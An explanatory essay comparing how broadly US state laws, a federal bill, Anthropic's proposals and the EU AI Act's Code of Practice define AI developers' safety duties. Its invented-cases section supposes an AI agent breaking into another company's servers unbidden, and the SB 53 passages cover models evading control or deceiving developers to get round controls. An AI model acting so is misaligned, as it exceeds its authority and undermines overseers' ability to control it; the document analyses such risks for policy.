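# How broad should the legal safety duties of AI developers be?

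## What makes a safety duty narrow or broad?

A legal safety duty is an obligation to protect other people from harm, and neglecting it can lead to a penalty or a lawsuit. Drivers owe such duties to pedestrians, and drug makers owe them to patients. Legislatures are now writing safety duties for artificial intelligence (AI), and they disagree about how much the duties should cover. A *minimal core* covers only a short list of extreme harms that nearly everyone wants to prevent, such as help with a biological weapon. A *broad scope* also covers harms that are smaller, more diffuse or more disputed, such as discrimination in hiring or damage to a user's mental health.

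*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that US state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly double the previous year's number, and that almost 150 became law. The press calls all of it "AI legislation", a label that the paper argues hides more than it reveals. Its example is two statutes that the media called landmarks. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 addresses bias in automated decisions, while California's SB 53 of 2025 addresses catastrophes from the most capable models, so the two have hardly any subject matter in common. One law can be broader than another in at least five respects, and any comparison has to specify which one is meant.

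### Developers, deployers and users

A *developer* trains an AI model or substantially modifies one. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own products or decisions, such as a start-up whose companion app runs on someone else's model, or an employer that ranks applicants with software it bought. A *user* is the person who operates the system. One company can be both a developer and a deployer. OpenAI, for example, trains its GPT models and runs ChatGPT on them.

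Curl and Rozenshtein count a bank that scores loan applications with AI among the end users, whereas the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, in *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), calls organisations in the bank's position deployers. The committee's term suits a discussion of duties better, because the people the bank's system can hurt are the applicants, who never operate it.

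The committee's paper also distinguishes two technologies that laws tend to treat differently. Automated decision systems are fairly simple tools that learn from past data to predict one thing in one setting, such as who will repay a loan. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Laws usually identify frontier models by *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. *Toward a Federal Framework*, CSIS's comparison of frontier laws and bills up to June 2026, reports a threshold of 10^26 operations in several US states and 10^25 for the EU's heaviest duties on models.

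### The five parts of a duty

The breadth of a safety duty depends partly on who bears it. Curl and Rozenshtein trace seven stages in the making and use of AI, from chip designers to end users, and a legislature can attach a duty at any of them. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have bound developers, auditors and the operators of large computing clusters. Two later laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, bind only developers.

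A duty's breadth also depends on which harms it covers. Curl and Rozenshtein sort harms into six kinds: disinformation, bias, loss of privacy, economic harm, security threats and psychological harm. A law can select harms by kind, by size, or by both. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, selects by both. It was still in committee in early September 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Its definition of *catastrophic risk* requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, and the harm must come from a single incident through one of a few listed causes. The definition would therefore not cover a model that contributed to a thousand deaths in a thousand separate incidents.

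The third part is conduct, meaning what the bearer has to do. It may have to publish, test, or report something, or prevent the harm. CSIS found four measures in every frontier regime it compared. The developer writes a *safety framework* (a plan for assessing and reducing the severe risks of its models), publishes it, often with redactions, assesses the risks, and takes steps to reduce them. Most regimes add a duty to report a *critical safety incident*, such as the theft of a model. Some of this conduct comes before any harm and some after. Curl and Rozenshtein think prevention is more valuable where nobody can undo the harm, but it requires lawmakers to guess what will go wrong. If lawmakers wait, they can learn from what does go wrong, but the first victims go unprotected.

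A duty also needs a standard for how much a company must do. The least demanding standard requires a company to follow the plan it wrote for itself. A *duty of care*, an open-ended duty to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, goes further. Colorado's act, as passed in 2024, required developers of high-risk systems to use "reasonable care" against algorithmic discrimination. Under the FRONTIER Act's standard for the very largest developers, licensed outside assessors would judge whether a company has reduced catastrophic risk enough that its model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. It is unclear how an assessor would compare the two.

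The last factor is enforcement. In California, the attorney general can sue. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, receive the incident reports and license the assessors, as Rep. Trahan's office explains in *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Elsewhere, enforcement depends on injured people suing. Curl and Rozenshtein would ask of any such arrangement whether somebody can observe compliance, whether an agency has the authority, skill and budget to act, and whether the consequences are large enough to deter. They also cite a finding from criminology that the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity. A statute with a large maximum fine but no inspectors may therefore be a weaker deterrent than it appears.

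### Narrow is not the same as mild

A narrow duty can still be strict. How many harms a duty covers and how strict it is are separate choices, and legislators have combined them in most of the possible ways.

The FRONTIER Act is narrow and severe. It covers a short list of harms, but according to PolicyRisk, a bill-tracking site, breaching an emergency order can bring civil penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful breach can bring up to ten years in prison. The California committee describes two federal documents, the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework (2023). These are broad, but they are guidance and carry no fines. The Blueprint alone covers unsafe systems, discrimination, privacy, explanation and the right to a human alternative.

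The American bill SB 1047 was stricter on models than the EU AI Act but covered far fewer harms. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and experts told CSIS that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found it too burdensome. The harms covered by the EU act include violations of fundamental rights.

A duty can also be narrow in whom it binds but broad in the harms it covers. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a federal proposal that applied only to models above 10^26 operations but defined their risks to include serious erosions of civil liberties and of competition. The duty would have bound very few companies but covered a wide range of harms. When people argue about the breadth of AI safety law, they usually mean the harms, so "narrow" on its own is best reserved for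 a duty that covers a short list of harms, whatever the penalty and whoever faces it.

### Where the idea of frontier law came from

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by two dozen researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, developed the case for a separate regime for the most capable models. It argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a new model without warning, that a model in wide use is hard to keep from misuse, and that models spread quickly. It proposed safety standards, reporting to regulators and some means of enforcement, possibly licences. Its examples of dangerous capabilities were the design of biological and chemical weapons by non-experts, catastrophic cyberattacks, the evasion of human control, and highly persuasive disinformation tailored to the individual. Current US definitions do not include such disinformation,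 so the proposal was in that respect wider than the laws that grew out of it. The paper presented the regime as one part of a broader regulatory portfolio and also called for urgent action on the risks of existing systems. Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of expert workshops on the proposal and its rivals, said more bluntly that discrimination, disinformation and job loss mostly do not come from the most advanced systems, and that a government that regulated only those systems would neglect these harms.

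### Three versions of the minimal core

People who favour a minimal core do not all have the same list in mind. There are three versions, each containing the one before.

- The *misuse core* covers deliberate mass harm by a person who uses a model. The standard examples are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN for short) and large cyberattacks.
- The *control core* adds loss of control, meaning a model that acts outside the control of its developer or user.
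- The *self-improvement core* adds automated AI research, in which models do much of the work of building better models.

US state laws on frontier AI have expanded from misuse to loss of control. According to CSIS, SB 53 was the first state frontier bill to add loss of control, and New York and Illinois followed. SB 53's text, which Counsel Stack reproduces, lists three risks: expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, and the model evading control. The second can be either misuse or loss of control, because it applies whether or not someone deliberately set the model loose.

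Self-improvement is a newer and more unusual core risk, because automated research does not itself injure anyone. If it belongs on the list, it is because it can increase other risks. When models speed up the development of models, abilities that help with weapons or with evading control could arrive before anyone has tested for them. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, reports early signs of this "recursive self-improvement" in today's systems. The company's statement of aims, reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, lists progress towards self-improvement with cyber threats, CBRN threats and loss of control as the main risks that a frontier framework should address. OpenAI has since called for mandatory national rules, with shared measures for tracking that progress. The state laws in CSIS's comparison cover loss of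 control but not self-improvement.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critical commentary on the blueprint, objects that there are no agreed methods for evaluating self-improvement, loss of control or even CBRN capability. It cites a 2022 federal law on reporting cyber incidents, which four years later still has no settled definition of a reportable incident. The objection applies to all three cores but seems strongest against the widest. An attack with a biological weapon leaves victims and leads to an investigation, whereas self-improvement leaves only a rate of progress. If developers and regulators cannot agree how to measure that rate, the duty cannot be applied.

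### Two meanings of "safety claim"

A "safety claim" can be a company's statement that its product is safe, for instance that it has tested a model and found that it gives no useful help with weapons. Tests and audits can confirm or refute such a statement. A safety claim can also be an assertion that some harm is a safety matter, as when a campaigner argues that biased hiring software belongs under AI safety. The breadth of the law depends on this second kind of claim, which is harder to settle with evidence because it is partly about what safety law is for.

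Official usage does little to clarify what counts as safety. CSIS takes safety to mean managing the risks from powerful models. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights is broad, but it has one principle for "safe and effective systems" and a separate one for discrimination. A legislator can therefore want a strict law against discriminatory software without calling it a safety law.

### Four invented cases

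Suppose first that a terrorist uses a frontier model to work out how to make a pathogen. This is the central case for every version of the core. The terrorist is plainly guilty, but the threat of punishment is poor protection against an epidemic, so the frontier laws place duties on the developer. Even here, the FRONTIER Act counts only assistance that is not publicly available, so it would not cover a model that repeated information found in any library.

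In the next case, a company gives an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own using software tools) a routine job, and the agent breaks into another company's servers to finish it, without being told to. This looks like the control core, but a break-in costing a few million dollars is far below the $1 billion threshold. The FRONTIER Act's separate list of critical safety incidents might still cover it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay whose author disclaims any legal training, points out that three of the four triggers on that list require no harm, and reads "loss of control" to include any model that breaks out of its test environment. The bill's definitions don't cover loss of control, so this reading is possible. If it is right, the developer would have to report the break-in even though it falls far short of what the bill considers a catastrophe, and the bill would require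 developers to report more than it requires them to prevent.

In the third case, a companion chatbot encourages a lonely teenager to self-harm. The harm is extremely grave for the family, but it falls on one person, the user has no malicious purpose, and the model has not escaped human control. The case therefore lies outside all three cores, but the law still applies to it. Curl and Rozenshtein mention a mother who sued the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, and the parents of a sixteen-year-old who sued OpenAI. A further question is whether the duty should rest with the developer that trained the model or the deployer that built the companion, which are sometimes the same firm.

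The last case is an employer's screening tool that marks down women. In a similar real case, according to the California committee, Amazon decided in 2015 against automating its hiring after it found that its system was excluding women. The system had learned from ten years of résumés that came mostly from men. This case is the furthest from the core because it involves no deaths or intent to harm, and the tool is probably a small predictive model that cost very little to train. Adding discrimination to the list of harms in a frontier law could still leave the tool uncovered, because neither the employer nor the vendor has trained a model using anywhere near 10^26 operations. To cover the tool, the law would have to change who bears the duty as well as which harms it covers.

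## What do the narrow laws require?

The narrow American laws grew out of SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a month later. The three states that have since enacted frontier AI laws kept much of the bill's list of harms but dropped most of what it required developers to do about them.

### SB 1047 and the veto

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) lists four kinds of "critical harm":

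- mass casualties from a CBRN weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

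The definitions set no number for "mass casualties", and the last item is a catch-all whose limits a court would have had to decide. For example, if a terrorist had used a model to help plan the bombing of a dam, the attack might have qualified even though it involved neither a CBRN weapon nor a cyberattack. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

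The bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, with lower thresholds for developers who fine-tuned such a model. Before training started, the bill required the developer to secure the model against theft and misuse, build a way to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol with a testing procedure. The developer also had to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to Inside Global Tech, the bill barred the developer from using the model or providing it to others if its assessment found such a risk. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

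An earlier version of SB 1047 was stricter. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a developer seeking a "positive safety determination" had to be able to reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability or was close to having one, which is hard to show for any capable model. In *Guide to SB 1047*, thezvi describes the later standard, reasonable care, as the default in common law, under which nobody has to prove a model safe or prevent every harm. But reasonable care is still an open-ended duty. After a disaster, a developer that had fully followed its own protocol could still have been accused of having an inadequate one.

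Newsom objected mostly to which models the bill covered. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and for applying stringent standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

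Newsom agreed in his message that California cannot wait for a major catastrophe before it acts, and allowed that a California-only approach may be warranted. He did not dispute the aim or the list of harms. His complaint about context arguably supports broader law, since it implies that a small model that helps decide who gets medical treatment would be a better target than a large one that plans holidays. He also mentioned that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous 30 days.

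### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models. Its June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections as near-term priorities. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes SB 53 as an attempt to put those recommendations into law. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 a stricter version of the same law.

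California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

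The definition excludes three kinds of risk. The first is risk from information that anyone can get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. Information available only from a rival's chatbot does not qualify for this exclusion. The second is risk from lawful activity of the federal government. The third is risk from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

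Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes their approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the protection of model weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. The statute lets each developer decide how to address these subjects. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new model. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments in the report, and must normally send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report dangers.

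Under SB 53, developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Theft of model weights and loss of control count only if they result in death or bodily injury, so a developer would not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied a frontier model and kept it on a server. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts once it has happened. The only incident that can count before anyone is hurt is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

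The penalty clause covers only large developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, but not for having a poor one. The legislature wrote in its findings that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the operative sections don't make that a duty.

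### What changed after the veto

The list of harms became broader in some ways and narrower in others. It now includes evasion of control as a separate item and replaces "mass casualties" with a specific number of people. A draft of SB 53 set that number at more than 100, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, so the final threshold of 50 made the law slightly broader. But the damage threshold doubled from $500 million to $1 billion, all the harm now has to come from one incident, and the list no longer has a catch-all.

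SB 53 also leaves out a kind of deliberate misuse that SB 1047 covered, in which a model gives someone precise instructions for an attack on critical infrastructure. SB 53 covers help with CBRN weapons, but it covers a cyberattack only when the model itself carries it out without meaningful human oversight. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to write malicious code, then itself breaks into a power grid and causes $2 billion in damage. This would probably have been a critical harm under SB 1047, but it appears to be outside SB 53. If the gang had handed the whole operation to an AI agent, SB 53 would cover it.

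The required conduct changed far more. The final law dropped the duty of reasonable care, the shutdown requirement, the annual audit, the ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risks, and the duties on operators of large computing clusters. Developers now have to say what they do about catastrophic risk and then do it. The committee's draft kept an audit requirement, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow, but the final law omits it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw the same shift in bills from New York and Michigan, which focused more on transparency and less on liability, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047.

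This history suggests that strict duties were a bigger obstacle than the harm list. Newsom signed SB 53 even though his stated objections to SB 1047 apply to it almost as well. SB 53 still identifies frontier models by 10^26 operations and ignores what a model is used for. Its main concession to his worry about adaptability is a yearly review of the definitions by the state's Department of Technology, which can only recommend changes. One governor's veto and signature are weak evidence, though, and the milder duties did not satisfy everyone. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that TechNet, a trade group, opposed SB 53 unless the legislature amended it, but added that some groups might not have had time to react to the latest changes.

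### New York and Illinois

New York passed its RAISE Act in 2025 and replaced the text before it took effect. The replacement became law on 27 March 2026, according to LegiPlex (2026), and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, the same three causes and the same exclusions. Its list of critical safety incidents is also the same, so New York, like California, does not require developers to report a theft of weights that injures nobody.

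New York's law imposes most of the same duties as California's, with a few changes. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. Its framework must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, while California requires only a description of its approach, so a vague plan may be harder to defend in New York. Large developers must also file a statement of who owns them, renew it every two years, and pay for a new office in the Department of Financial Services that administers the law. That office can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements, so New York could require more disclosure without new legislation. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The law gives injured people no new right to sue.

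Negotiations also weakened the requirements and penalties in New York's RAISE Act. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final act has lower fines than the original proposal and lacks the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts.

Illinois restored the audit requirement in SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026. Illinois is the third state to adopt the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets the same fines as New York's law. The audit requirement starts a year later and has no equivalent in California or New York (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

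The engrossed version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses California's thresholds, causes and exclusions. It sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and protects whistleblowers. It also delays the duty to have a safety framework until 2028. The auditor must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the developer, and must see unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

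The auditor's main job is to report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, which includes following its own framework. The auditor also examines internal controls and can recommend improvements. But the act does not require anyone to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so a developer with an undemanding framework could receive a clean report. The audit does provide some assurance that the published framework describes what the developer really does.

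### The FRONTIER Act, clause by clause

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, uses the states' definition with some changes. The definition in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* starts with "a foreseeable, material risk", so the duties apply before anyone is harmed. The model must "materially contribute" to the harm, which excludes trivial help but allows for other causes, including a human attacker.

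An event qualifies if it causes 50 deaths or serious injuries, counted equally, or $1 billion in property damage. The monetary threshold covers only property damage, so a cyberattack that halted a country's payments for a week would qualify only if enough of the harm could be counted as deaths, serious injuries or property damage.

The harm must occur "in a single incident". According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an earlier discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, does not require the deaths, injuries or damage to come from a single incident. Under that draft, many small harms from one model might together count as a catastrophe.

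The first cause in the federal definition is help with developing or releasing a CBRN or cyber weapon that is not otherwise publicly available. This is broader than the state laws, which require "expert-level" help and do not list cyber weapons. The federal definition would therefore cover a gang that breaks into a power grid with model-written code. The other causes, crimes by an unsupervised model and evasion of control, are the same as in the state laws, as are the exclusions.

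The bill would require developers to do more than any of the state laws do. Large developers would have to write and follow a safety framework that meets minimum requirements set by the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, so a developer could no longer comply by following a weak plan. Large developers would also have to register with the government and undergo an annual compliance audit. Licensed assessors, called independent verification organisations, would have access to the very largest developers' unredacted records at any time. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to make the rules on frameworks and licensing. Breaches of the reporting and verification duties would carry penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

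Incident reporting is also broader, because theft of weights and loss of control count even when nobody is injured. However, the Under Secretary may make rules that raise the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending that bring a developer under the law, which would release some companies from it. The summary mentions no power to lower those thresholds or to add a cause to the list.

The emergency orders are the strongest power in the bill. If the Secretary of Commerce finds that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning one that is present or impending, the Secretary can suspend or restrict its development, its deployment or its use inside the company. An independent verification organisation that reaches the same view must refer the matter within 72 hours. The process then runs as follows:

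1. On a preliminary determination, the Secretary can issue a provisional order, which expires after 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too close for that.
2. A final order requires a written finding. It expires after 90 days, and the Secretary needs a fresh finding to renew it.
3. Each order must state its basis, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting it. Once the developer meets those conditions or the risk has passed, the Secretary must lift the order.
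4. The developer can ask for an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to the federal courts in Washington.

The bill would create a federal power to restrict or stop a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, and only one department could use it.

How often the Secretary could use this power depends on the word "impending". The risk is clearly impending if a terrorist group is already using a model to build a weapon. But a model that could help such a group, if one emerged, may pose a risk for years without that risk ever being impending. SB 1047 would have set a lower bar by prohibiting the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, although the developer would have been the first to judge whether it did.

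### Anthropic's two lists

Anthropic, an AI company that such a law would bind, published its own proposal in June. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) lists four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development in key domains that could accelerate or amplify the other three. Anthropic says it chose these four because they involve severe harm that is difficult to reverse and that frontier AI could plausibly enable in the near term. It expects the list to change. The framework recommends using SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

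The proposed duties go well beyond SB 53. Developers would test their models for all four risks and publish summaries of the results. Every six months they would publish a report on the risk that remains after their precautions. An independent evaluator would review that report and say publicly whether it disagreed with the developer's conclusions. Penalties would rise with repeated violations and with the company's global revenue. The framework states that there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter unsafe models, but it lists several options without choosing one. In the fullest version, an agency could prohibit further deployments if a risk assessment or an independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe in any of the four categories.

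Anthropic has since shared a draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's article of 5 November, describes it as an early, private draft. Under the draft, the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term danger, and only if the harm would exceed SB 53's thresholds for casualties or damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to block the model, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it could order the halt itself.

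On this account, automated research is no longer a ground for blocking a model. That is probably easier to defend than it looks, because a judge would need evidence of a path from the model to mass casualties, and the ability to do research is only part of such a path. If a model's research ability made a biological attack feasible, Commerce could still apply for an order on the biological ground. But if an order is available only when a catastrophe is near, the law makes little use of the early warning that progress in automated research could give. The loss would be smaller if the draft's testing and disclosure duties still cover automated research, which the law firm's article leaves open.

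### Which core each instrument adopts

| Instrument | Status | Harm threshold | Listed causes | Main conduct | Enforcement | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed September 2024 | Mass casualties, or $500 million for cyberattacks and autonomous crimes | CBRN weapons; attacks on critical infrastructure; autonomous crimes; comparable grave harms | Reasonable care, shutdown ability, audit, no release at unreasonable risk | Suit by attorney general | Misuse and part of control |
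| SB 53, California | In force since 1 January 2026 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion, in one incident | CBRN help; autonomous cyberattack or serious crime; evading control | Published framework, transparency reports, incident reports in 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation | Control |
| RAISE Act, New York | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | As SB 53, with 72-hour incident reports and ownership statements, but no whistleblower rules | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Control |
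| SB 315, Illinois | Takes effect 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | As SB 53, with 72-hour incident reports and annual audits | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Control |
| FRONTIER Act, US House | In committee in early September 2026 | As SB 53 | As SB 53, plus help with cyber weapons | Framework to federal minimum, audits, outside assessment of the largest developers | Up to $1 million per violation per day; emergency orders | Control |
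| Anthropic's framework | Company proposal, June 2026 | Follows SB 53 | Biological weapons; cyber operations; loss of control; automated research | Tests, six-monthly risk reports, independent evaluation | Fines scaled to revenue; options for blocking models | Self-improvement |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Private draft, reported November 2026 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion (for blocking) | Biological weapon; cyberattack; escape from control (for blocking) | Tests, safety plans, outside review | Court order to halt a model | Control, for blocking |

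All three enacted laws go beyond deliberate misuse. In SB 53, the California legislature's findings refer to catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", with loss of control among the examples. But the state laws don't fully match the control core, because they omit large cyberattacks that a person directs with a model's help, which even the misuse core would include.

SB 1047 is harder to classify. It covered much of the control core, although its list of critical harms had no separate item for loss of control. The list included serious crimes committed by a model under limited human oversight, and developers would have had to report autonomous behaviour that no user had requested if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

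Anthropic's framework is the only one of the seven to include self-improvement, but it covers fewer kinds of weapons than the state laws do. It names biological weapons and omits chemical, radiological and nuclear ones, which SB 53's definition includes. A developer would have to test whether its model could automate dangerous research, but apparently not whether it could help someone make a nerve agent.

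## What happened where the duties were broad?

Two of the best-known broad AI laws suffered setbacks in 2026. The European Union postponed its duties on high-risk AI systems six days before most of them were due to apply, and Colorado repealed its law on algorithmic discrimination before it took effect. China, by contrast, has had broad rules on generative AI in force since 2023. A law can be delayed or repealed because it covers too many kinds of harm, because it binds too many firms, or because those firms are powerful enough to block it. The European and American setbacks therefore don't prove that broad duties can't work, and covering fewer harms would help only if the range of harms caused the setbacks.

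### Systems and models in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which became law in August 2024, regulates AI systems separately from the models inside them. A system of any model size counts as high-risk if it serves a sensitive purpose, such as hiring, lending or education, or if it is a safety component of a product such as a medical device. The company that puts a high-risk system on the market must manage the system's risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and check its data for bias. Public authorities and some private companies that use such systems must also assess the effects on fundamental rights, according to *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a critique by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group.

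A separate set of duties applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who must assess and reduce *systemic risk*. The Act's definition of the term, which the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reproduces, has three parts:

- The risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
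- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model.

The Act presumes that a model above its compute threshold has high-impact capabilities.

This definition covers many kinds of harm, but only where the risk is specific to the most capable models. A frontier model that discriminates violates a fundamental right, but much smaller models discriminate too, so it is debatable whether that risk qualifies. The Act left the question open, so it had to be answered when the Code of Practice was drafted.

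### From six risks to four

The Code is voluntary and sets out one way for developers to comply with the Act. Independent experts chaired the drafting, and hundreds of people from companies, universities and civil society took part. The list of risks the Code singled out became shorter over eight months.

| Version | Risks singled out |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyberattacks; CBRN weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination |
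| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyberattacks; CBRN weapons; loss of human oversight, including automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyberattacks; CBRN weapons; loss of control, including automated AI research; harmful manipulation |
| Final version, July 2025 | The same four |

A summary by the law firm DLA Piper lists six risks from the first draft. The drafters later dropped only discrimination from that list and merged automated research into loss of control. The second draft's secondary list of risks to consider included privacy violations and child sexual abuse images, and the third draft added discrimination to it.

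The second draft selected risks partly by whether a model's developer could meaningfully assess them, and the drafters evidently thought that discrimination met this criterion. They were worried about models making high-stakes decisions about large numbers of people, and about products inheriting illegal patterns from the underlying model. Three months later, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explained that the drafters had narrowed the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They still considered the omitted risks serious but thought other rules dealt with them better. They named the Act's chapters on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

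CDT disputed both reasons. Against the first, it cited research on dialect prejudice, which found that larger models understood African-American English better but could be more prejudiced against its speakers. If bias gets worse as models grow, it is at least partly a frontier risk. This reply is clever because it accepts the drafters' own test, but it relies on evidence about one form of prejudice, and a risk that increases with scale isn't necessarily specific to the largest models.

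CDT's reply to the second reason is stronger. It went through the other laws and found gaps in each:

- A product built on a frontier model may not be a high-risk system at all. If it is one, its maker only has to manage risks that it can reduce through the product's design or through technical information, which may not include a bias in someone else's model.
- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
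- The Digital Markets Act binds only companies that the EU has designated as gatekeepers, and it doesn't require them to assess risks to fundamental rights.
- The GDPR's application to AI models depends on a case-by-case judgment about whether the model contains personal data.

The draft also did not require model developers to tell the companies building on their models what they had done to find bias in the training data. Those companies would have had to deal with discrimination without much of the information they needed.

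Industry critics raised different objections. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, called some provisions too complex and said that some went beyond the Act. *EU AI Act*, comments on the first draft from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, warned that work on the listed categories would take resources away from risks better supported by recent evidence. CDT (2024) made a similar criticism of the first draft, which it thought favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over existing harms to rights.

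### What the final Code requires

The final version, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of July 2025, requires every signatory to assess the four specified risks. It must also look for others, which works as follows:

1. The developer compiles a list of risks that its model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code gives examples to draw on, including discrimination, privacy, public mental health, the environment and concentration of power.
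2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk.
3. It decides which of them are systemic. To qualify, a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale.

Suppose a developer finds that its new model ranks women's CVs below men's. It would have to consider discrimination when compiling the list, but it could then drop the risk on the ground that older and smaller models do the same thing, so the problem isn't specific to the frontier. It could not drop the risk that the model helps someone make a nerve agent, because the Code already classifies that risk as systemic.

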